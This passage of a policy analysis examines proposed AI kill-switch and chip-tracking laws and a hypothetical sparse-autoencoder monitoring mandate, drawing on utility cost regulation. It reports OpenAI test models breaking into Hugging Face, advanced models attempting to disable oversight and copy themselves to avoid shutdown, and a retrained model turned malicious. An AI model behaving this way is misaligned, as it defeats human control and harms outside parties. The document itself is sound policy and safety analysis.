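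| A company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that much in 25 days.

### Who would judge the switch

Much like the law on positive train control, the bill specifies a capability rather than a device. A company could stop a model by cutting power to its servers, blocking requests or revoking access keys, as long as the result satisfied DHS.

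The bill's approach is close to the opposite of cost-only review. DHS could judge whether a company's switch works, but nobody would review what the company spent on it, and the bill gives AI developers no right to recover the cost. Cost comes up only in a requirement that DHS consider the burden on small businesses when it updates the definitions of who and what the bill covers.

If evidence showed that shutdowns usually came too late to prevent harm, DHS could add graduated steps in its yearly rules, but only Congress could drop or replace the requirement for a shutdown capability.

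The bill's testing provisions are weak compared with its penalties. DHS could investigate a company and demand documents at any time, but the bill requires an audit only after an emergency order and does not require anyone to test the switch beforehand. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could cover a company whose switch failed in an emergency.

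The timetable is also odd because DHS would have to issue binding rules within 90 days, very little time for a technical regulation, and publish its voluntary standards three months later. The yearly updates would let DHS correct early mistakes. But the bill exempts the nonpublic information companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. Although some secrecy is sensible for security controls, this exemption would make it hard for outside researchers to tell whether the switches work.

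### What a shutdown can reach

Shutdown works best on a hosted service, because every request passes through computers that the company owns or rents. Companies can already do this to some degree. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of the law and cites the case as a reason for the bill.

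That case shows the need for a clear legal process more than for a switch. The bill probably would not supply that process, because DHS could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred. A model that was merely capable of dangerous hacking would not meet that condition. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter, said the bill would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase appears in the graduated framework that DHS must consider, but not in the emergency power.

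A developer's shutdown switch cannot stop copies of a model that other people run on their own hardware, so a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the model. If a large cloud company hosted such a model and met the revenue test, the bill would require that company to be able to stop its own service. DHS must consider how developers distribute their weights when it updates the definitions, but new definitions would not enable a developer to shut down copies that other people run.

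The bill is less clear about unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But that condition appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing. A company that qualified because of one popular model might also need a switch for an unreleased one. If DHS applied the revenue test to each model separately, even a newly released model would be exempt at first, because it earned nothing the year before. SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring shutdown capability before training began.

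Shutting down a model can also harm people who depend on it. If a hospital or an electric utility relies on a model for its daily operations, an emergency order could interrupt services that were working properly. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses in general. The bill tells DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and backup systems could reduce that risk. Without backups, officials might hesitate to use the switch when a model is most important.

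A shutdown also cannot undo harm a system has already done, such as copying private data or damaging a network. It can prevent only further harm, and only once somebody has noticed the problem.

### The breach that prompted the bill

On July 21, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week before OpenAI's disclosure. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an internal evaluation that prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation".

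The bill excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition of it requires a controlled environment. DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models left that environment and entered another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of "structured testing", which the bill does not define separately.

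Even if the exclusion did not apply, the breach would have to fit one of the four kinds of incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, described the breach in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) as a case of a system doing what it was told. If so, the models may have pursued an intended goal by an unintended route, and it is unclear whether that counts as loss of control. The sponsors could fix much of this by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

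### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Lieu points out that AI systems increasingly take actions, such as making financial transactions, instead of just answering questions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, adds that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid a shutdown. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this is better evidence of the bill's political prospects than of how well a switch would work.

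Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety. Reason's article compares the bill to drone rules that it describes as improving safety on paper while holding back an American industry.

The objection about speed is strong against emergency orders but weaker against the capability requirement, because a company could use its own switch without waiting for DHS. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers the point about innovation by comparing the switch to brakes, arguing that developers who can stop their systems will release them faster and sell them for riskier uses. That is plausible for some customers, but if the switch helps their business, companies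 have reason to build it without a law.

Misuse of the emergency power is a more serious concern, because the definition of loss of control sets no minimum harm. A model that pursued a trivial unintended goal could technically trigger the power. Any order would have to be proportionate, and DHS would have to report it to Congress. A court could review the order, but asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend it, so a company could lose days of business before a court ruled on whether the order was justified.

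Airport baggage screening gives some support to Thierer's worry about minimum standards, because certified machines there kept running at outdated standards. But a weak minimum can still help if some companies would otherwise do less. For hosted models, the bill would probably cost little and add little, since developers can mostly switch them off already. Incident reports might be more useful, because DHS would learn within weeks if a model had resisted a shutdown.

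The bill has 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu joins the party's leadership.

### Checking where chips are

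The Chip Security Act concerns the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States requires a license to export the most advanced ones, but smugglers can divert a chip after a lawful sale. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a specific technique, "location verification," on the chips the bill covered.

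The leading form of location verification relies on signal delays. Satellite positioning would be a poor choice because its signals can be faked and often do not penetrate data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Instead, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key and replies. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

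maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a message from a nearby chip. Using servers in several places narrows the estimate.

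*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this method relatively imprecise but highly feasible within two to four years. Engineers have since built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could deploy the method through a firmware update. Nvidia's own tool can identify the country a chip is in about as accurately as other internet-based location services, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. That accuracy would often be enough to detect a shipment to the wrong continent, but not a move between neighboring buildings, and it might not be enough near a border.

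The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable on a large scale and could weaken the chips' security. It compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. A researcher found a major flaw in that chip. The comparison is imperfect because a location check need not give anyone access to a customer's data, but badly designed firmware could still create a vulnerability.

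In March 2026 an industry group that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account. As with PSNH's fuel-price analysis, lawmakers depended on the company to share its evidence, which was some of the best available.

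Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that on November 30 the company announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, which already covered more than 100,000 processors. This shows that Nvidia can deploy the software widely, but not how many diverted chips it would catch. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a separate rule in November to address Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

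### Who could change the method

By June 2026 the bill no longer required one particular technique. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered for the annual defense bill, would require a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Signal-delay checks would qualify, but so could on-site audits or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The Commerce Department would have one year to issue a final rule and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

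Under this version, the department would study possible mechanisms before writing the rule. Two years after enactment, it would begin yearly reviews of how well the mechanisms worked, what they cost and how easily someone could tamper with them. It could then require better mechanisms without returning to Congress. It could also waive requirements on competitiveness and security grounds, after giving congressional committees 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. New Hampshire's law, by contrast, let only the plant's owner request a variance.

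The amendment would not direct the department to require physical changes to a chip for location checks, or a kill switch that could disable the chip. This answers some of the security objections, but it also means the mechanism would produce evidence for investigators without stopping a smuggled chip from working.

The official cost estimate does not show whether the checks are worth their price. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional employees. It does not count what companies would spend on security mechanisms to obtain an export license, because nobody is entitled to a license. Companies' costs could be far larger than the published figure, or small if they only had to install software.

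The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the final defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the chip provisions had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final text, so the one-year deadline and the department's power to revise the method could still change.

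## What cost-only review would do with an AI safety mandate

No commission sets the price of using an AI model. A developer charges what customers will pay, and if a law requires it to install safety equipment, it covers the cost from revenue or investors' money. A cost-only reviewer would have nothing to do unless someone else had agreed to reimburse the developer. That could be a government agency buying AI under contract, taxpayers funding a subsidy or tax credit, or customers paying regulated rates.

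### Who would pay

The US government already reviews costs when it agrees to reimburse a contractor's expenses. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.201-3 Determining reasonableness*, a cost is reasonable if "in its nature and amount" it does not exceed what a prudent person would incur in running a competitive business. This resembles the prudence test for utilities but is harder on the company, because a contractor's costs are not presumed reasonable. If an official challenges a cost after an initial review, the contractor must prove that the cost is reasonable. The rule also calls for particular care with firms that face little competition, which might include a developer of one of the most capable models.

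The rule that uses the word "nature" also directs officials to consider federal and state laws, and whether the cost is ordinary and necessary for the business. If an official relied on that word to question whether a safety technique was worth buying at all, a developer could answer that a statute required the technique. The official would then be left to review only the amount, much as the New Hampshire commission was.

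Reasonableness is only one of five conditions a contractor's cost must meet, according to a summary on the legal site LexBlog. Another is allocability, which means the cost has to belong to the contract. A monitoring system protects all of a model's users, so an agency would normally owe only its share. If the government accounted for 5 percent of the model's use, it would pay about $3.5 million toward a $70 million system. Agencies also buy many AI services at a fixed price, like any other customer, and when they do, they have little reason to examine the developer's costs.

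A legislature could instead pay developers directly. A grant that covered all prudent costs would recreate the New Hampshire arrangement with taxpayers in place of electricity customers. A tax credit that covered only part of the cost would give developers a reason to economize even if nobody audited them. With a 25 percent credit, a developer would still lose 75 cents of every dollar it spent unnecessarily. It would also have a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, and tax officials would have to decide which spending qualified.

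The third possibility is to regulate AI companies as utilities. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, proposes using the law of networks, platforms and utilities against concentration in the AI industry. That law includes rules that make a company serve all customers on equal terms or keep its lines of business apart. Such rules do not entitle a company to recover its costs. An AI developer would have that right only if a regulator also set its prices.

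Even then, a developer would probably have less reason to pad its spending than an electric utility has, because AI equipment ages quickly. At a return of 8.30 percent, a $67 million asset earns its owners about $58 million if it is written off over twenty years, but about $11 million if it is written off over three. In the earlier model of padding, with an excess return of 2 percentage points, padding with a three-year asset pays only if the regulator disallows less than about 3 percent of unnecessary spending, compared with 11 percent for a twenty-year asset. A developer's customers can also leave more easily than most electricity customers, for instance by running a freely available model themselves, so a right to charge them would be worth less.

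### Why the costs would be hard to audit

Federal auditors object to very little of what contractors spend. Redstone GCI, a consulting firm that advises government contractors, cites an official report for fiscal year 2023 in which auditors examined $186 billion of costs and objected to $1.1 billion, or 0.6 percent. The auditors of the Merrimack scrubber removed a similar share, about 0.5 percent. These low rates do not show how much waste there was, and waste would be even harder to recognize in AI safety work.

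Much of that work shares chips and staff with product development. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a computing run that its safety and product teams both use. If the product team would have paid for the run anyway, the safety work added nothing to the cost. If the teams split the bill evenly, safety cost $5 million, and if the safety team asked for the run first, it might book the whole $10 million. An auditor can require the company to apply one rule consistently, but can't tell from the invoices which rule is right. The 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations let officials disallow costs that a contractor had not adequately supported. That helps when time sheets are missing, but not when the company has documented a split that charges a generous share to safety.

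Other costs don't appear on invoices. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An auditor can price the extra computing, but can hardly price the business lost when customers leave because the model is slower or refuses a harmless question. If a law repaid only invoiced costs, developers would favor techniques that are expensive to build but barely slow the model, even if a cheaper technique with a small slowdown worked better. If it also repaid lost sales, the reviewer would have to judge claims about people who would otherwise have become customers.

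Prices also fall fast. About a year later, Anthropic described a new generation of these filters that needed one-fortieth as much computing as a baseline design. A reviewer who judged a developer's 2025 bill by 2026 prices would be using hindsight, so a bill that looks absurd a year later can pass. The reviewer would do better to ask whether the developer should have waited. If the price of a job halved every year, work costing $20 million in mid-2024 would cost $5 million in mid-2026, and a careful manager would put off as much of it as the deadline allowed. A law that rewarded early completion, as New Hampshire's did, would encourage developers to do the work sooner, at higher prices.

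Cicala's finding about coal and gas suggests that reviewers do best when they can compare a cost with a market price. A monitoring system fitted to one company's private model has no market price, and published experiments mostly use much smaller models. In the scrubber case, a competitor, TransCanada, partly made up for the lack of a price comparison by challenging PSNH's assumptions. An AI developer would object strongly to showing a rival how its model works and how much computing it buys. A reviewer would probably agree, so the people best able to dispute the cost would not see the evidence for it.

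### A hypothetical law

The following law is invented, but the research discussed with it is real. In July 2024 Congress requires the developers of the largest language models to monitor those models with sparse autoencoders by January 1, 2027. It declares that this monitoring serves the public interest, promises to repay "all prudent costs" from a public fund, and limits a federal reviewer to cost-only review. Legislators rely on a cost estimate of $40 million for one developer.

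A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers give it a label such as "legal language" or "insults" based on which texts make it nonzero. A monitor can raise an alarm when certain features are nonzero.

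Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, write the translation as two steps:

features = σ(W₁ × activations + b₁)

rebuilt activations = W₂ × features + b₂.

The SAE learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. In these SAEs, σ sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. Training pushes the rebuilt activations to match the originals while penalizing the number of active features. The SAE therefore describes each activation with a few features, many of which turn out to correspond to one recognizable idea each.

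The main alternative is a linear probe, a simple formula applied directly to the activations. Researchers train it on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A probe is cheap, but somebody has to decide in advance what it should detect. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

In July 2024 the choice would have looked reasonable. Neurons, the units inside a network, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used SAEs to separate such mixtures into readable features in a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. In May 2024 they reported that the method also worked on one of the company's commercial models.

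By the deadline the developer has charged $70 million to the project. The auditors find that staff mistakenly included $3 million for computing time on an ordinary product test in August 2025. The remaining $67 million is $27 million more than the estimate. The estimate covered one model, but the developer has since released two more and had to train new SAEs for each, because an SAE fits only the model it was trained on.

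### The evidence before the deadline

By March 2025 the developer has spent $12 million and has $55 million still to spend. That month Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results that would have worried it. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intent, including users who hid it behind jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected SAEs to do well on this test because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

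A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not classify even the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool and did not call them useless. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple methods.

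Three months later, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study why training GPT-4o on narrowly bad material, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, made it malicious on unrelated subjects. One model trained this way suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model's features before and after this training. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most, then tested what happened when they turned each one up or down.

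Ten features strongly controlled the bad behavior. The most powerful seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the retrained models. In some cases the researchers could detect the problem from this feature before it showed up in their ordinary tests of the model's answers. A probe for harmful requests would not have been designed to find this feature.

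In October 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, described how the Japanese company Rakuten used detectors built on SAE features to look for personal data. According to Mallagundla and Patel, these detectors worked better on real traffic than other probes, although they were trained on synthetic data. By October 2025 the hypothetical developer has spent $30 million.

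*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that SAEs may be weaker at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the DeepMind and OpenAI results well and the Rakuten result less well, since personal data is a known target. The distinction also exposes a problem with the hypothetical law, which requires "monitoring" without specifying whether that means catching known harms or looking for new ones.

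More doubts followed in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data where the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild a model's activations fairly well and still miss most of what a monitor needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's work with as few active parts as an SAE. Yet Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

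The question of whether neurons mix unrelated ideas reached a wide audience on October 15, 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the belief that they do, which is the main reason for using SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early evidence for this belief. For example, a neuron thought to respond to both cats and cars responds to V shapes. In a preliminary audit of one open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main function. If that is right, a developer could study the neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them.

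Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and other researchers disagreed about its importance. In 2023 Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new figure for GPT-2 XL of about 70 percent, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the March 2025 tests, thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, since harmless-looking neurons might do something dangerous in combination. This matters a great deal for a safety monitor, which is supposed to catch rare cases.

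Two sets of measurements followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of the neuron activations studied in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In one family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A person or program interpreting those neurons would therefore have much more to read in the larger models, which are the ones the law covers.

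Anthropic published two studies of neurons on November 23. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they tested neurons as safety tools. Neurons needed no extra training and detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in retrained models, a use similar to OpenAI's earlier use of an SAE.

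A study by Mallagundla and Patel from the same month favors SAEs. They built monitors that label the topic of each word while a model is writing, and found that monitors without an SAE had to be several times larger to do as well. They used small models and ordinary business topics such as billing and law, so the result may not carry over to detecting dangerous behavior in a large model.

The evidence on the whole favors training a simple detector directly to catch harms that people can describe in advance. The case for SAEs is stronger when the goal is to find unexpected behavior, but developers may soon be able to do some of that work more cheaply using neurons. The neuron results are only weeks old, and researchers still disagree about what they mean. A reviewer deciding in January 2027 whether the developer's SAEs were a good safety measure could defend either answer.

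### What the reviewer would do at each date

A cost-only reviewer does not have to answer that question. The table shows what would happen if the reviewer checked the developer's account during the work. The first two columns of figures exclude the misbooked $3 million.

| Date | Spent | Still to spend | What the newest evidence favored | Disallowed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Nothing | $67 million | SAEs | Nothing |
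| March 2025 | $12 million | $55 million | Linear probes, for known harms | Nothing |
| October 2025 | $30 million | $37 million | SAEs, for unexpected behavior and at least one commercial use | $3 million |
| November 2026 | $65 million | $2 million | Trained classifiers for known harms, perhaps neurons for unexpected behavior | $3 million |
| After January 1, 2027 | $67 million | Nothing | Unsettled | $3 million |

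The only disallowance comes from the August 2025 booking error, which the auditors would have found regardless of the research results. Regulators allow the $27 million above the estimate because the law covered the new models and the developer could not monitor them with the old SAEs. The public fund pays $67 million at the end whether SAEs are excellent or useless.

The reviewer would still consider research on cheaper ways to comply. Smith and colleagues found that adjusting an existing SAE with chat data worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. A skilled manager should have known this after March 2025. If the developer later spent $6 million training a new SAE for the chat version of a model, when adjusting the old one would have cost $1 million, the reviewer could disallow the other $5 million. However, the reviewer could not use the same publication to question whether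 the developer should have built an SAE at all.

The hindsight rule would bar the reviewer from judging a decision made in March 2025 by anything published later. That excludes both the neuron studies, which might make the spending look foolish, and the toxic-persona result, which makes it look wiser. But the rule depends on what the company knew or could have known, and an AI developer may know a good deal before it publishes. If the company's own researchers had found in late 2024 that probes beat SAEs, the reviewer would have to consider that finding when judging any later decision. To learn of it, the reviewer would need the company's internal research notes, which are among the records the company would most want to keep private.

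The New Hampshire commission held that a utility must keep re-examining a large project while it builds. A similar duty would have helped the hypothetical developer most in March 2025, when 82 percent of the money was unspent. An honest memo at that time would have recommended a linear probe for known harms and a smaller SAE project for research. The developer could not have followed all of this advice and still complied with the law. It could have added the probe, a better detector than the taxpayer-funded SAEs, but only at its own expense, because the fund repays only the costs of complying and the law does not require a probe.

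An update in October 2025 would have been more favorable to SAEs, and one in November 2026 less so. A developer that stopped work after the first memo and restarted after the second might have spent more than one that ignored both. These shifts are a reason to update at sensible points, such as before training an SAE for a new model, to give any single publication limited weight, and not to punish a company for continuing when the evidence is mixed.

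If nobody is allowed to act on the memo, the fund loses no money when it goes unwritten. A reviewer who followed the reasoning in the scrubber case would therefore call the failure to write it bad management but take back little or no money. The memo would matter more if it reached legislators, who could change the requirement while most of the money was still unspent.

### If the developer can withdraw the model

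The result could change if the developer were free to stop offering the covered model. The New Hampshire commission widened its review on similar grounds, reasoning that PSNH had to install a scrubber only if it kept running the plant. Withdrawing an AI model is usually easier than closing a power plant. The developer could move its customers to a smaller model that the law did not cover, or leave the market and let them switch to a competitor.

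The reviewer would then ask what a prudent company would have done in March 2025 with its own money at stake. The hindsight rule requires the reviewer to use forecasts from that time, so the remaining cost is the $28 million left in the original estimate, not the $55 million the developer went on to spend. The reviewer would compare that $28 million with the profit the developer expected from the model, before subtracting any further monitoring costs.

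| Situation in March 2025 | Prudent choice | Disallowed | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot withdraw | Install the SAEs | $3 million | $67 million |
| It can withdraw, and expects $200 million from the model | Install the SAEs | $3 million | $67 million |
| It can withdraw, and expects $20 million from the model | Withdraw the model | $58 million | $12 million |

In the last row, the reviewer disallows both the booking error and the $55 million spent after March 2025. The Conservation Law Foundation made the same argument about the scrubber, and the range-of-reasonableness test would be an obstacle here too. The argument also weakens with time. By November 2026, only $2 million would be left to spend, so withdrawing the model would make sense only if it were expected to earn less than that.

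It is unclear whose money the reviewer should consider. At Merrimack the question was whether customers would save by buying power elsewhere. Under the AI mandate, taxpayers pay for the monitoring and the developer keeps the profit, so a model can be worth keeping for the company but a bad bargain for the fund. A reviewer who counted only the public's side would have to put a value on the harm the SAEs prevented, which a cost-only reviewer has no power to do.

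Because a developer is free to withdraw its model, the review would depend on how profitable the model is. The DeepMind results would not affect the comparison unless customers cared enough about monitoring quality to change what they bought. A developer with a profitable model would keep offering it and recover the cost of its SAEs, however little the SAEs caught.

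## Clauses that let a mandate follow the evidence

A legislature that names a technology can also say what should happen if the evidence changes. Timing matters because each contract the company signs makes it more expensive to stop. Long (2008), in *Merrimack Station Scrubber Project*, told the New Hampshire commission on September 2, 2008 that PSNH had spent about $10 million. The contracts for the scrubber and chimney were ready, and PSNH had expected to sign them that week. By March 2009, the company's cancellation study put the unrecoverable cost at $128 million, an average increase of nearly $20 million a month.

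PSNH gave the public a higher figure. According to NH Business Review's *Ongoing debate*, the company said in early 2009 that customers would have to cover roughly $230 million in contracts even if the project stopped the next day. The gap may exist because a buyer who cancels a contract often owes less than the full price. But legislators who heard only the larger number would have thought half the money was already gone.

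The table gives model wording for seven clauses, using the scrubber as the example.

| Clause | Model wording | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent methods | The company may use any other method that it shows will remove as much mercury by the same date. | The company applies and the environmental agency decides |
| Technical variance | The agency may change the method, level or date if the named technology is unlikely to work at this plant. Anyone affected may ask. | The agency |
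| Cost trigger | If the estimate rises 25 percent above the figure in this act, the company signs no more contracts until the commission has compared alternatives. The commission has 90 days. | The commission |
| Reopener tied to tests | If full-scale tests show another method achieving the same result at half the cost, the agency must reconsider the requirement within 90 days. | The agency |
| Duty to report adverse evidence | Every six months the company must update its case for the project and disclose the assumptions behind it. | The company |
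| Independent testing | The agency picks an engineer, at the company's expense, to check the estimate before construction and test the equipment afterwards. | The agency |
| Expiry date | The requirement lapses on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. | The legislature |

### Letting the company choose another method

An equivalency clause disrupts a project little, because nothing changes unless the company proposes an alternative. If it does, the agency needs engineers to review the proposal, which takes time out of the construction schedule. The clause's main weakness is that the company may not want to apply. PSNH could earn a return on a scrubber, so it had little reason to suggest a cheaper device, and the clause probably would not have changed its decision in 2008 or 2009. A company could also define equivalence too narrowly. Carbon injection might match a scrubber on mercury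 without removing the sulfur that New Hampshire's legislators also wanted to cut.

Minnesota let utilities propose the technology from the start. The Minnesota Legislature's *Mercury Emissions Reduction Act of 2006* (2006), which became law four weeks before New Hampshire's act took effect, set a goal of removing 90 percent of the mercury from the state's large coal plants. By July 2007, utilities had to install continuous mercury monitors or adopt another method approved by the state's Pollution Control Agency. They had to use at least six months of readings as a baseline. Each utility then had to propose the available technology most likely to reach the goal, and give the cost and expected results of every alternative it had considered.

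The agency had 180 days to assess a plan's health benefits, feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The utility commission then had 180 days to decide, giving "due consideration" to the agency's technical assessment. The Minnesota Legislature's *Mercury Emissions-Reduction Plan Approval* still requires the commission to order a plan that meets the law's requirements unless the plan fails to increase environmental and health benefits or imposes "excessive costs" on customers.

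Xcel Energy's plan for two units at its Sherburne County plant, known as Sherco, went through this process. The agency's assessment, *Review of Xcel Energy's Sherco Units 1 and 2 Mercury Reduction Plan* by Kohlasch, Jackson and McCarron, reports that the company identified 22 technologies and found six feasible. The agency expected all six to remove similar amounts of mercury, but at very different costs.

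| Method | Capital cost per unit | Cost per pound of mercury, at 90 percent removal |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon injection, with plain or treated carbon | $6 million | $29,000 |
| Coal cleaning with carbon injection | $210.5 million | $322,000 |
| An added fabric filter | $250 million | $138,000 |
| An added fabric filter with carbon injection | $254 million | $141,000 |
| New sulfur and dust controls with carbon injection | $289 million | $198,000 |

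Xcel chose plain carbon injection. PSNH might not have been able to meet New Hampshire's law that way for a few million dollars, because carbon works better on some kinds of coal than others and the two plants burned different kinds. But Minnesota's regulators saw the alternatives before Xcel built anything, while New Hampshire's commission had no power to compare them.

Minnesota Power used the same freedom to build a system closer to Merrimack's scrubber. For unit 4 of its Boswell plant, it proposed a semi-dry scrubber, a fabric filter and carbon injection to meet both state and federal rules. POWER reported a planned cost of about $350 million. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Minnesota Power Marks Completion of Emissions-Reduction Project At Boswell Plant*, the project cost about $260 million and was designed to cut mercury by 90 percent.

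Environmental groups argued that the agency should also have assessed replacing the unit with a gas plant, which Minnesota Power had mentioned in its filing. The state's court of appeals disagreed, reasoning that the legislature had meant to regulate coal plants, not replace them, so closing one was not an "option" the agency had to assess (Bjorkman, 2014, *In the Matter of Minnesota Power's Petitions for Approval of its Boswell*). Minnesota's regulators could therefore compare devices without having to consider closing the plant. New Hampshire's commission, by contrast, could consider whether PSNH should have closed Merrimack but not whether a different filter would have been better.

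### Variances and California's valve law

A variance limited to technical grounds would not have changed the scrubber decision, whether someone had requested it after $10 million had been spent or after $128 million had, because the serious doubts were about the scrubber's price and the plant's future, not whether it would remove enough mercury. New Hampshire's variance clause did mention economic infeasibility, but only the owner could use the clause.

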